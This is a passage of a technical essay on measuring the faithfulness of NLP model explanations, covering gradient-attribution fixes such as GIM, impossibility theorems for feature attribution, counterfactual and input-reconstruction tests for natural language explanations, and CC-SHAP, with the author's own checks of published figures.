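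An attention head computes a score for each position in the text. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values at each position. If one score falls, the other weights rise. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with three positions that have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Removing the first score shifts all the weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only when both scores are removed, which shifts all the weight to the third position.

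The paper calls this attention self-repair. It also proves that the gradient of the affected scores is close to zero. Let *s*ⱼ be the weight of position *j*, and let *g*ⱼ be how fast the model's output rises with that weight. The gradient for the score *a*ⱼ simplifies to:

gradient for *a*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ × (*g*ⱼ − Σ *s*ₖ*g*ₖ), summed over all positions *k*

The sum is the weighted average of the *g* values. If all positions with substantial weight have nearly the same *g*, each of those values is close to the average, so the bracket is close to zero. In the example, the first position has a gradient of 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0.

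The word itself can still get a nonzero score, because it affects a head's output through the value at its position as well as through its attention score. The slope for the value is the attention weight, here 0.5, so the score still reflects the value's effect, and self-repair hides only the word's role in directing attention.

To find out how common the effect is, Edin and colleagues selected groups of attention scores in which several positions contributed substantially to the output. They removed the two largest scores separately and then together. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on FEVER, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, as in an OR model. They estimated these effects from gradients within the attention layer, without rerunning the rest of the model, so that other components could not compensate as well. The measurements therefore show that attention compensates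 locally, but not how much this changes the final answer.

### Correcting the gradient

GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, leaves the model's predictions unchanged but alters the backward calculation of gradients in three ways:

- **Softmax temperature.** GIM recomputes the attention weights with a temperature of 2, which makes them more even. Positions with different values then receive more weight, so the terms in the bracket no longer cancel as completely. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 0 with the values 1, 1 and 0 give the first position a gradient of about 0.0045. With the more even weights, the same formula gives 0.030.
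- **Layer normalisation.** This operation rescales a layer's numbers to a standard size. If removing a component halves their size, the rescaling doubles whatever remains and partly hides the loss. GIM treats the scaling factor as a constant.
- **Products.** If a model multiplies 2 by 3, input times gradient gives each factor a score of 6, which adds up to twice the output. GIM halves the gradients, so each factor gets 3.

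The last two corrections come from earlier work. Edin and colleagues tested GIM on six datasets and seven models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The following results are for FEVER. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are shares of the original output, so 0.69 means the output fell by 69% on average as the test removed words. AttnLRP, an earlier method that also modifies the backward calculation, is the source of GIM's rule for products.

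| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better): LLaMA 1B | LLaMA 8B | Qwen 1.5B | Sufficiency (lower is better): LLaMA 1B | LLaMA 8B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InputXGradient | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| GIM | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

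GIM is far better than InputXGradient, but it is only slightly better than AttnLRP on the two LLaMA models and worse than AttnLRP on the small Qwen model. The method and the test both replace tokens with a space token, so these results don't have the mismatch found in the 2020 study. The comparison leaves out Occlusion and other perturbation-based methods because they take too long on large models and long texts.

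These scores are weak evidence that attention self-repair caused the older methods' poor results. Correcting for layer normalisation and products substantially improved the scores on every model. The temperature change improved them further on most models, but sometimes made explanations less faithful on Qwen 1.5B. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that a higher temperature affects gradients in several ways, so they cannot attribute the improvement to self-repair. In a newer version of the paper, removing the temperature change often made little difference.

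That version, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, also tests whether GIM finds a model's circuits, the internal components that carry out a task. The main measure is how much of the full model's preference for the correct answer remains when only the highest-ranked connections are kept, averaged over circuits of different sizes. GIM scored 2.13 on average and the next best method 1.56. The full model scores 1 by definition, so the selected parts preferred the correct answer more strongly than the whole model did. A high score shows that a method found components that support the answer, but a circuit without the opposing components does not behave like the full model.

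Edin and colleagues defend giving credit to redundant components with an analogy from Judea Pearl, who studies causality. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Removing either shot alone would not have saved him, but both soldiers are responsible. By contrast, a backup component that contributes only after another one fails deserves no credit, because it played no part in the original output. Whether to remove components one at a time or together depends on the causal question.

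### Insensitivity to the model's weights

An attribution method has a more serious fault if its scores hardly depend on what the model has learned. Researchers can check for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and computing the explanation again. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that some saliency maps barely changed. Such a map cannot explain what the model learned, even if it highlights sensible parts of the image.

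Multiplying gradients by the input could rank words the same way for a trained and an untrained model. Suppose two words have one-dimensional embeddings of 10 and 1. A trained model has gradients of 0.2 and 0.8 for them, which gives products of 2.0 and 0.8. An untrained model has gradients of 0.6 and 0.3, which gives 6.0 and 0.3. The first word ranks higher both times because its embedding is so large, although the trained model is four times as sensitive to the second.

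Atanasova and colleagues measured how well word scores from trained and untrained models agreed with human rationales, but they did not compare the two sets of scores directly. For InputXGradient with the L2 norm on BERT and e-SNLI, the mean average precision was 0.624 with training and 0.254 without, compared with 0.297 for random scores, so the word scores clearly depended on the trained weights. For the LSTM on Movie Reviews, the same method had a precision of 0.110 with training and 0.107 without. That small difference may reflect the model more than the method, because this LSTM had barely learned the task. Two very different rankings can also agree equally well with the annotators, so similar precision doesn't show that the scores stayed the same.

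Passing the check is weak evidence of faithfulness. Random word scores would pass it too, because they change every time one draws them.

### One score for several questions

Because words can be redundant, a single score per word cannot capture every sense in which a word is important. The following table compares the OR model with *f* = *x*₁ AND *x*₂, which outputs 1 only if both words are present.

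| | *x*₁ OR *x*₂ | *x*₁ AND *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when one word disappears from the full text | 0 | 1 |
| Gain when one word appears in an empty text | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first row gives the Occlusion scores. With two words, the Shapley value is the average of the first two rows, so it gives the same explanation for both models. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't show whether deleting a word would change the prediction. The Occlusion scores do show this, but the zeros for the OR model don't show that removing both words changes the output, because a model that always outputs 1 would get the same zeros.

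Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves, provided the range of possible models is moderately rich. Neural networks easily meet this condition. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

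An example with one input shows how completeness can hide a model's behaviour. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1. Model A outputs the input itself. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as the input increases from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 as the input reaches 1. Both outputs differ from the baseline output by 1, so any complete method has to give the input a score of 1 in both models. But increasing the input to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.8. The score doesn't show the direction of this change, which can be found by running each model once more.

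The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not that they usually do. It doesn't apply to gradients with an L2 norm, which scored best in the 2020 comparison, because they are neither complete nor linear. Their good scores therefore don't contradict it.

A second limit arises when features carry overlapping information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that no feature ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here seems to mean that the ranking orders every pair of features. Equally good models can rely on different features. Suppose one model uses mainly "boring" and another mainly "dull". A faithful ranking has to differ between the two models, so it is not stable. A ranking that puts the same word first for both is wrong for one of them, and a ranking that ties the words is not complete.

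A proof assistant has checked the preprint's theorems, which rules out errors in the derivations but does not show that the assumptions fit language models. The worked results concern decision trees and Lasso, a form of linear regression. The theorems have little practical consequence for the Copenhagen tests, because these measure an explanation's faithfulness to a particular model, which does not require the same explanation for every model. Under rationale consistency, explanations should even differ when the models' activations do.

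### Validating a method for a stated use

Impossibility results do not rule out useful attribution methods. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what an explanation is for. They argue that once the task is clear, running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can work better than many complex attribution methods. For example, to learn whether deleting "empty-handed" would change a prediction, one can delete it and run the model again.

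Attribution scores are still useful alongside reliable direct checks because the number of possible checks grows quickly with text length. A text of 27 tokens, about the average length in e-SNLI, has 27 single tokens to remove, 351 pairs and about 134 million possible combinations. Researchers can use an attribution method to choose a few promising combinations, then test those directly. To validate the method, they can compare the combinations it ranks highest with the results of an exhaustive search on short texts. The exact limits that Edin and colleagues computed for reviews of up to twelve words make this comparison possible. Good results on short texts might not carry over to long ones, which can contain more redundancy.

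The 2020 results provide this kind of validation for one narrow use. On e-SNLI and the tweets, removing together the words selected using gradients with the L2 norm damaged BERT's performance much more than removing random words did. One could therefore use this method to choose which words to mask in similar texts, but not to find out whether a word supported or opposed the predicted class, because an L2 norm has no sign.

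## Two tests for explanations written in natural language

The masking test works only if an explanation picks out input words, but a natural language explanation (NLE) is a new sentence. For the pair about the adult with the stick, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) gives the human explanation "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The phrase "using hands" appears in neither sentence of the pair, so it cannot be masked. One could mask "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed", but this would test only the words, not what the explanation claims about them. The absurd explanation "An adult who holds a stick is empty-handed" contains the same three words and would get the same score.

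In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) proposed two tests that avoid this problem. The counterfactual test inserts words that change the model's prediction and checks whether the new NLE mentions them. The input reconstruction test builds a new input from the reasons in an NLE and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The only earlier faithfulness tests for NLEs that they knew of, by Sarah Wiegreffe and others, were pass/fail checks of whether a model's labels and NLEs react similarly to noise and depend on the same input words. The 2023 tests give percentages instead.

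### Four set-ups

The study compared four kinds of model that Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) defined in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. The four kinds differ in whether one model or two produce the label and the NLE, and in whether the NLE depends on a label.

| Set-up | Abbreviation | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, without label | MT-Re | One model predicts the label and writes the NLE, each from the input alone |
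| Joint, with label | MT-Ra | One model predicts the label, then writes the NLE from the input and that label |
| Separate, without label | ST-Re | One model writes an NLE from the input, then another predicts the label from the input and the NLE |
| Separate, with label | ST-Ra | One model writes an NLE for every possible label, then another scores each label with its NLE and picks the best |

For the pair about the stick, the last set-up would write one argument for entailment, one for neutral and one for contradiction, and output the label whose argument led to the highest score.

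In the separate set-ups, the label predictor receives both the NLE and the original input. It can therefore ignore the NLE, so NLEs from these set-ups are not necessarily more faithful. An earlier system by Camburu and colleagues prevented this by predicting the label from the explanation alone, which lowered accuracy from about 84% to 82%.

All the models in the 2023 study were versions of T5-base, a Transformer that turns one text into another. Atanasova and colleagues trained them on three datasets:

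- **e-SNLI**, where they predicted the correct label about 88% of the time.
- **CoS-E**, which contains common-sense questions with three possible answers. Accuracy was 66–68%.
- **ComVE**, where the task is to pick which of two sentences violates common sense. Accuracy was 84–86%. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 4*, give the example of "John put a turkey into a fridge" and "John put an elephant into the fridge".

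### The counterfactual test

Let *y* be the model's prediction for an input. The test inserts a run of words *W* into the input, and the model then gives a prediction *y*′ and an NLE *e*′. The new NLE is unfaithful if:

*y*′ ≠ *y* and *W* ∩ *e*′ = ∅

The second condition means that *W* and *e*′ share no words, so an NLE passes if it mentions at least one inserted word. In the following example, the inserted word is "blue".

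| | Original input | After the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | "Man in a black suit, white shirt and black bowtie playing an instrument …" | The same |
| Hypothesis | "A tall person in a suit." | "A tall person in a blue suit." |
| Prediction | Neutral | Contradiction |
| NLE | "Not all men are tall." | "A man is not a tall person." |

The new prediction is reasonable because a black suit is not blue. But the reason given in the NLE is the man's height, which cannot explain the change because both versions of the hypothesis describe a tall person.

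### Finding words that change the prediction

Most insertions leave a prediction as it was, so Atanasova and colleagues trained another T5 model, the editor, to suggest promising ones:

1. Take a training text, replace one to three consecutive tokens with a gap, and give the editor this text along with the label that the tested model predicts for the full text.
2. Train the editor to restore the missing tokens. It learns which words tend to occur with each label.
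3. For a test input, choose four random positions and open a gap at each in turn, without removing any words. Give the editor a label that the tested model did *not* predict.
4. Generate four candidates for each position and run the tested model on every altered input.

The 2023 editor follows the design of MiCE, a method for changing a classifier's prediction with small edits, introduced in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020). MiCE's editor replaces existing words, using gradients to choose which ones, and searches over several rounds. When trained on the classifier's own predictions, it produced the desired label for 91.5 to 100% of texts, depending on the task, but changed 17 to 33% of the words on average. The 2023 editor succeeded for only 38 to 55% of inputs. Its advantage is that it keeps all the original words, so the insertion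 must have caused any change in the prediction.

As a baseline, Atanasova and colleagues inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, again with four words at each of four positions. They took the words from WordNet, a lexical database. The editor may have had more attempts than this baseline. e-SNLI and CoS-E have two alternative labels per example, so if the editor generated 16 candidates for each one, it had 32 attempts.

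The number of attempts matters because one successful insertion is enough for an input to count as a failure. If each insertion had a 3% chance of exposing an unfaithful NLE, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 16 insertions would do so is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. With 20 insertions, it is about 46%. A larger search could find more unfaithful NLEs, as Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge, so results from searches of different sizes are not directly comparable. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for example, reuses the test with 20 insertions per input, all written by a GPT model.

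The formal condition should also accept paraphrases, but the automatic version only matches words. It would wrongly fail an NLE that mentioned a "navy" suit instead of a "blue" one. To see how often this happened, one author read the first 100 test inputs for each model, 800 in total, and found no paraphrases. Four set-ups on three datasets would make 12 models and 1,200 inputs, so the check presumably left some models out. Even so, missed paraphrases probably had little effect on the results.

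### Results of the counterfactual test

The table shows the percentage of all test inputs for which an insertion changed the prediction and the new NLE did not mention it.

| Set-up | e-SNLI: random | Editor | CoS-E: random | Editor | ComVE: random | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, without label | 23.5 | 34.2 | 37.3 | 40.6 | 29.7 | 40.9 |
| Joint, with label | 20.4 | 25.2 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
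| Separate, without label | 20.2 | 24.2 | 41.6 | 44.0 | 31.1 | 36.4 |
| Separate, with label | 20.4 | 28.5 | 35.4 | 40.1 | 29.1 | 38.0 |

The editor found more unfaithful natural language explanations (NLEs) than the random baseline every time. The two methods can find them for different inputs, so the share found by at least one method lies between the larger of their individual shares and the sum of both. For the joint model with the label on ComVE, this range is 31.6% to 57.1%.

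Each figure should equal how often an insertion changed the prediction multiplied by how often the NLE then omitted the insertion. On ComVE, for instance, the editor's insertions changed 49.0% of the predictions of the joint model with the label, and the NLE omitted the insertion in 64.48% of those cases, which gives 31.6%. This works for 20 of the 24 figures, but not for the editor's four results on e-SNLI.

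| e-SNLI, editor | Prediction changed (%) | Insertion then omitted (%) | Product (%) | Published total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, without label | 51.73 | 56.13 | 29.0 | 34.15 |
| Joint, with label | 42.17 | 49.33 | 20.8 | 25.16 |
| Separate, without label | 42.28 | 69.68 | 29.5 | 24.18 |
| Separate, with label | 38.21 | 64.80 | 24.8 | 28.47 |

At least one number in each row must be wrong. The separate set-up without the label has the lowest rate of unfaithful NLEs according to the published totals but the highest according to the products. The e-SNLI results therefore cannot show which set-up is the most faithful, although the rate is between about 21% and 34% whether it is taken from the totals or the products.

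The totals also depend on how often insertions change a model's predictions. If insertions change 20% of one model's predictions and its NLEs never mention them, its total is 20%. If insertions change 50% of another model's predictions and its NLEs mention them in half of those cases, its total is 25%. The first model gets the better score even though its NLEs failed every time an insertion changed a prediction.

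The share of omissions among changed predictions avoids this problem. With both sources of insertions, it was 49–70% on e-SNLI, 73–84% on CoS-E and 64–83% on ComVE. In nearly every setting, most NLEs did not mention the words that had changed the prediction. Atanasova and colleagues write that NLEs omitted random words more often than the editor's words, and suggest that the reason is that the random words were rarer in the dataset. Their table shows this pattern in only seven of 12 comparisons, and never for the separate set-up without the label.

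The high rate on CoS-E may be partly due to the dataset's human explanations, from which the models learned to write NLEs. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), which introduced the dataset, acknowledges that many explanations remained noisy after quality checks. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) notes that later work also judged them to be poor. One model in the 2023 study justified the answer "debt" with "debt is the only option that is not something that can be paid back". A model that learned to write such sentences would often fail to mention an inserted word, whether or not the word affected its answer. Its NLEs would still be unfaithful, but better training data might be enough to improve them.

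### Whether an omission shows unfaithfulness

An inserted word can change a model's prediction without appearing in its explanation for the new prediction. In one example, the premise is "Two women having drinks at the bar" and the hypothesis is "Three women are at a bar". The model correctly predicts contradiction. When the editor changes the hypothesis to "Three women are together at a bar", the model predicts entailment, and its explanation, "Two women are three women", doesn't mention "together".

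This NLE is false as a statement about the world, but it may be an accurate account of the prediction. The word "together" could have made the model give less weight to the numbers and treat the two groups as the same. The NLE would then describe the model's mistake correctly and still fail the test.

Atanasova and colleagues recognise this possibility but expect it to be rare, particularly with insertions, and did not measure how often it occurs. They argue that the NLE should mention the insertion anyway, because adding it changed the prediction. This is a fair requirement for an explanation of why the prediction *changed*, but the models were trained to explain why a label fits a single input, and they generated the new NLE without access to the original version.

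An NLE can also be faithful but incomplete. Annotators for e-SNLI only had to mention one of the elements that made a pair neutral or contradictory, and models trained on their explanations may do the same. If a premise describes two men in black suits and the hypothesis describes three men in blue suits, the NLE "Two men are not three men" gives a real reason but omits another, the colour of the suits. Incompleteness is a weaker defence when only the inserted word supports the new label, as with the blue suit.

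Some insertions also make little sense. On ComVE, one model initially rejected "Everyone hates paying taxes" in favour of "Nobody hates paying taxes". When the random baseline changed the second sentence to "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes", the model rejected that sentence instead. Few people would expect an explanation to mention "ardently". But the model gave the same NLE both times, "Paying taxes is a good thing", which is at best a reason for the original choice. The NLE is therefore suspect even without the test's requirement that it mention the inserted word.

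The test can also pass an unfaithful explanation, because an explanation can mention the inserted word without giving it the right role. In the example of the man in the black suit, "A blue suit is a suit" would pass, although it doesn't explain why the model predicted contradiction.

Atanasova and colleagues do not treat their percentages as estimates of how many NLEs are unfaithful overall, because the test covers only predictions that changed after an insertion and its result depends on the editor. They suggest that few failures could be evidence of faithfulness. This would be convincing only if the editor had changed many predictions, since an editor that rarely changes them will find few failures with any model.

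### The input reconstruction test

The other test applies the idea behind sufficiency to NLEs: if an explanation gives the model's reasons, those reasons alone should lead to the same prediction. Let *x* be the input, *e* the NLE, and *R* a procedure that turns them into a new input *r*. Then:

*r* = *R*(*x*, *e*)

*e* is unfaithful if the predictions for *r* and *x* differ

*R* only has to keep the highest-scoring words when the explanation is a highlight, but it has to turn the sentence in an NLE into a valid input for the task. Atanasova and colleagues therefore wrote separate rules for e-SNLI and ComVE.

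For e-SNLI, they used the fact that many explanations follow a few templates. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) had listed these templates in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* to find inputs that made a model contradict its own explanations. These are some of the templates:

| Label | Templates |
|---|---|
| Entailment | "X implies Y"; "X is the same as Y" |
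| Neutral | "Not all X are Y"; "Just because X doesn't mean Y" |
| Contradiction | "X is not Y"; "X is the opposite of Y" |

The test uses X as the new premise and Y as the new hypothesis. In one example, the premise describes people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is "The people are having a chat before going into the work building." The model predicts neutral and generates the NLE "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The new premise is "People are talking" and the new hypothesis is "They are having a chat". The model predicts entailment for this pair, so the reason in its NLE does not lead to its original prediction. A more likely reason for predicting neutral is that the premise does not indicate whether the people are about to go into the building.

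For ComVE, the test keeps the sentence that the model rejected and replaces the other one with the NLE. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", a model rejected the second and generated the explanation "Monkeys have short necks." A model that relies on this reason should still reject "Monkeys have long necks" when the explanation is the other option. Instead, it rejected the explanation.

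Atanasova and colleagues could not find a rule for CoS-E, whose explanations are open-ended and do not follow templates. One question asks why nobody could understand a drunk person, and the correct answer is "slurred speech". The explanation is "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking." To build a new input from it, they had to write a new question, "What do drunk people have difficulty with?", and replace the option "slurred speech" with "speaking". They suggest training a model on a small number of human examples to make such changes.

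### Results of the reconstruction test

On ComVE, the substitution works for every input. On e-SNLI, the templates produced a new input for only 39 to 45% of test instances. The published percentages of unfaithful NLEs use all test instances as the denominator, including those for which the templates produced no new input. Dividing these percentages by the share of instances with a new input gives the failure rate among the NLEs tested.

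| Set-up | e-SNLI: reconstructed (%) | Unfaithful, of all (%) | Unfaithful, of reconstructed (%) | ComVE: unfaithful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, without label | 39.5 | 7.7 | 19.5 | 36.9 |
| Joint, with label | 44.9 | 7.8 | 17.4 | 40.3 |
| Separate, without label | 40.0 | 9.7 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Separate, with label | 43.3 | 9.3 | 21.5 | 28.5 |

Atanasova and colleagues point out that the test found considerably more unfaithful NLEs on ComVE than on e-SNLI. Averaged over the four set-ups, the published rates are 32.1% for ComVE and 8.6% for e-SNLI, a ratio of 3.7. After the division, the e-SNLI average rises to 20.7% and the ratio falls to 1.6. Much of the gap therefore comes from the e-SNLI test skipping NLEs. The corrected rates cover only NLEs that follow a usable template, and the others could be more or less faithful.

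The paper's text gives a rate of up to 14% for e-SNLI, but the highest figure in its table is 9.7%. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) repeat the 14% figure and attribute the difference between the datasets to the test's task-specific design.

The templates worked for fewer than half of the NLEs, although Atanasova and colleagues say that the templates cover 97.4% of the explanations in the training set. This figure appears to come from a misreading of Camburu and colleagues, who report that they discarded 2.6% of the SNLI *test* set. They kept any explanation that matched a template or contained a negation such as "not", so the templates alone may cover far less than 97.4%.

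### What the new inputs test

The templates can misrepresent an explanation. Camburu and colleagues note that "A woman is a person" can correctly explain two opposite labels. It explains why "A woman is in the park" both entails "A person is in the park" and contradicts "There is no person in the park". But the template "X is Y" turns the explanation into the premise "A woman" and the hypothesis "A person", which suggests entailment in both cases. A model that correctly predicted the contradiction would fail the test, although its explanation was sound.

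The human explanation of the pair about the stick has a similar problem. If the test matched it to "X implies Y", the new premise would be "Holds a stick" and the new hypothesis would be "using hands so it is not empty-handed". A model would probably predict entailment, but the correct label for the original pair is contradiction.

An uninformative NLE, by contrast, can pass easily. When Camburu and colleagues collected e-SNLI, they found that some annotators had written "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]". The template would turn this back into the original input, so the prediction would stay the same. They had annotators replace such explanations, which together with other uninformative ones made up 11% of the dataset. A model that had learned to write this way would have scored nearly perfectly on the test.

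An irrelevant NLE can pass the test on ComVE. The rejected sentence remains in the input, so the model only has to rate it as less sensible than the NLE. For example, the model should still reject the sentence about the elephant in the fridge if the NLE is "Paris is in France". Passing this version of the test therefore does not show that the NLE gives a sufficient reason for the prediction.

Failing the test can be misleading too, because NLEs are worded differently from the sentences in the task, and a model may reject one for its unusual wording. In ComVE's training set, "not" makes up about 4.5 of every 1,000 words in the correct reasons, but apparently fewer than one in 1,000 in the sentences that models have to judge. Three of the four ComVE failures that Atanasova and colleagues print have an NLE with "not", such as "Lawyers do not treat people." This is only weak evidence, since human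 reasons often contain the word as well. One could test whether the wording matters by giving the models true sentences with and without "not" and checking whether they reject the negated ones more often.

### Where the two tests disagree

On ComVE, the joint set-up with the label has the lowest rate of unfaithful NLEs on the counterfactual test, both with the editor (31.6%) and with random words (25.5%), but the highest on the reconstruction test (40.3%). Differences in accuracy cannot explain the high reconstruction failure rate, because the separate set-up with the label has the same accuracy (86.4%) and a failure rate of 28.5%.

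Four set-ups are too few to show that the tests conflict in general. If the two rankings were unrelated, the best set-up on one test would still be the worst on the other a quarter of the time. The ComVE test set has 1,000 instances, so the choice of test inputs is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 22.7% and 40.3%. But the tables do not show how much the results vary when the same set-up is retrained.

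On e-SNLI, whether the two tests agree depends on which of the inconsistent counterfactual figures are correct. The rank correlation between the counterfactual test and the corrected reconstruction rates is −0.4 using the published totals for the editor. Using the products instead, it is 0.8, and the joint set-up with the label does best on both tests. The disagreement between the tests may therefore be specific to ComVE.

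The separate set-ups may have done better on ComVE's reconstruction test because their label predictors receive NLEs as part of their input during training, which makes a sentence worded like an explanation less unusual for them. The joint models learn to write such sentences but are not trained to judge them. If this is the cause, the test partly measures how familiar a model is with the style of explanations.

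The results also give little support to the expectation that an NLE is more faithful if the label predictor can use it. Atanasova and colleagues write that the separate set-up without the label was more faithful than its joint counterpart in most cases, but in the tables it has the lower rate in four of eight comparisons, and one of these four is the editor's doubtful result on e-SNLI. Atanasova and colleagues also report that NLEs written without the label tend to be less faithful. They were less faithful in nine of the 12 comparisons on the counterfactual test, but did better on ComVE's reconstruction test in both the joint and separate set-ups.

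## Whether these tests measure faithfulness or self-consistency

Both tests for natural language explanations compare a model's outputs with one another and do not examine the computation that produced them. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure self-consistency (agreement among a model's outputs) and that researchers should not call this faithfulness.

### The objection

Suppose two models give the same label and the same NLE for every possible input. In one, the explanation draws on the computation behind the label. In the other, the label and the explanation come from two networks that share no parameters, and the explaining network has only learned which sentences usually accompany which inputs. Any test that compares only outputs must give both models the same score, so if faithfulness concerns how a model reaches its label, such a test cannot tell which model is faithful.

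Parcalabescu and Frank treat self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They add that a pass is only provisional, because the next edit might expose a contradiction. For example, researchers took some time to notice that models trained on natural language inference could predict labels correctly without the premise. Parcalabescu and Frank compare output tests to a long police interrogation, and a test of a model's inner workings to a lie detector.

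The objection amounts to rejecting the model assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg described, under which two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way. Anyone who accepts that assumption doesn't need to examine the models' internal workings.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) defend the word "faithfulness" in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. They argue that if inserting a word changes a model's output, the experimenter has learned that the model's reasoning depends on that word in that context. The test then checks whether the explanation reflects this dependence.

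This reply works for part of an NLE's content. "A blue suit is not a black suit" implies that the colour mattered, which an experimenter can check by changing the colour. It also implies that the model compared two colours, but the model may have learned instead that any colour word in a hypothesis signals a contradiction. Inserting "blue" would change the label in either case, while inserting "black" would distinguish the two. Output tests can therefore reveal more than a single insertion does, but they cannot distinguish models that behave identically on every input.

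### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that needs no edited inputs. CC-SHAP compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation:

1. Estimate the Shapley value of every input token for the answer.
2. Divide each value by the sum of the absolute values, which gives every token a share between −1 and 1.
3. Do the same for each token of the explanation, and average the shares over all these tokens.
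4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if the shares are in the same proportions, 0 if the lists are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

If *a*ⱼ is the share of input token *j* in the answer and *e*ⱼ its average share in the explanation, then:

CC-SHAP = Σ *a*ⱼ*e*ⱼ / (√Σ *a*ⱼ² × √Σ *e*ⱼ²)

The following shares are invented.

| | "stick" | "empty-handed" | "adult" | CC-SHAP |
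|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | |
| Explanation A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Explanation B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

Explanation A draws on nearly the same words as the answer, while explanation B depends mostly on a word that hardly affected it.

Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, using 100 examples per task. The models were GPT-2 and versions of LLaMA 2, Mistral and Falcon with 7 to 40 billion parameters. These are some of the results for ComVE:

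| Model | Passed counterfactual test (%) | Passed input reconstruction (%) | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75 | 76 | −0.04 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, chat | 86 | 19 | −0.03 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 75 | 48 | 0.11 |
| Falcon 7B | 22 | 95 | 0.02 |
| Falcon 40B | 17 | 0 | 0.11 |

The results of the two Copenhagen tests differ here even more than they did on T5. Over all 11 models, the rank correlation between them is only about 0.2. Parcalabescu and Frank take such differences as further evidence that the tests do not measure faithfulness. But the differences show only that the tests cannot all measure the same thing, so one of them could still measure faithfulness.

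CC-SHAP agreed most often with the counterfactual test. For each model and task, Parcalabescu and Frank correlated the CC-SHAP scores of the 100 examples with their pass-or-fail results. Of the 55 correlations, 23 were at least 0.10 and five were −0.10 or lower. The highest was 0.42, and the average was about 0.07. With 100 examples, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.20 to be statistically significant. Nine positive correlations did, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The agreement is therefore real but weak. Parcalabescu and Frank call it substantial on every dataset, although no model's correlation exceeded 0.12 on e-SNLI.

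### Whether CC-SHAP escapes the objection

Parcalabescu and Frank concede that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency, but they consider it a step closer to the model's inner workings. The step is small because CC-SHAP never uses the model's weights or activations. It estimates Shapley values by masking parts of the input and recording how the output probabilities change, so two models with the same output probabilities for every masked input get the same score.

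CC-SHAP also inherits the problems of Shapley values, which give the same scores to *x*₁ OR *x*₂ and *x*₁ AND *x*₂. Suppose a model labels a film review negative if it contains "boring" or "dull", but writes a particular explanation only if it contains both. In a review with both words, each word contributes half to the label and half to the explanation, so CC-SHAP is a perfect 1, although the label and the explanation follow different rules. The estimates are also rough, since for an input of 27 tokens, the procedure samples 55 of about 134 million possible combinations.

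CC-SHAP also ignores what an explanation says. It compares only how much each input word contributes to the label and to the explanation. "An adult who holds a stick is not empty-handed" and "An adult who holds a stick is empty-handed" could draw on the same input words to much the same degree. A true explanation may also need "adult" as its grammatical subject even if that word had no effect on the label. A false explanation can therefore score high and a true one low, which casts doubt on Parcalabescu and Frank's view that similar contributions are necessary for faithfulness.

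Parcalabescu and Frank list stability as an advantage of CC-SHAP. When they repeated the ComVE experiments three times, the models wrote different explanations each time and the other tests' results varied considerably, but the CC-SHAP scores hardly changed. This stability could also mean that the score depends little on what an explanation claims.

### Mentioning everything

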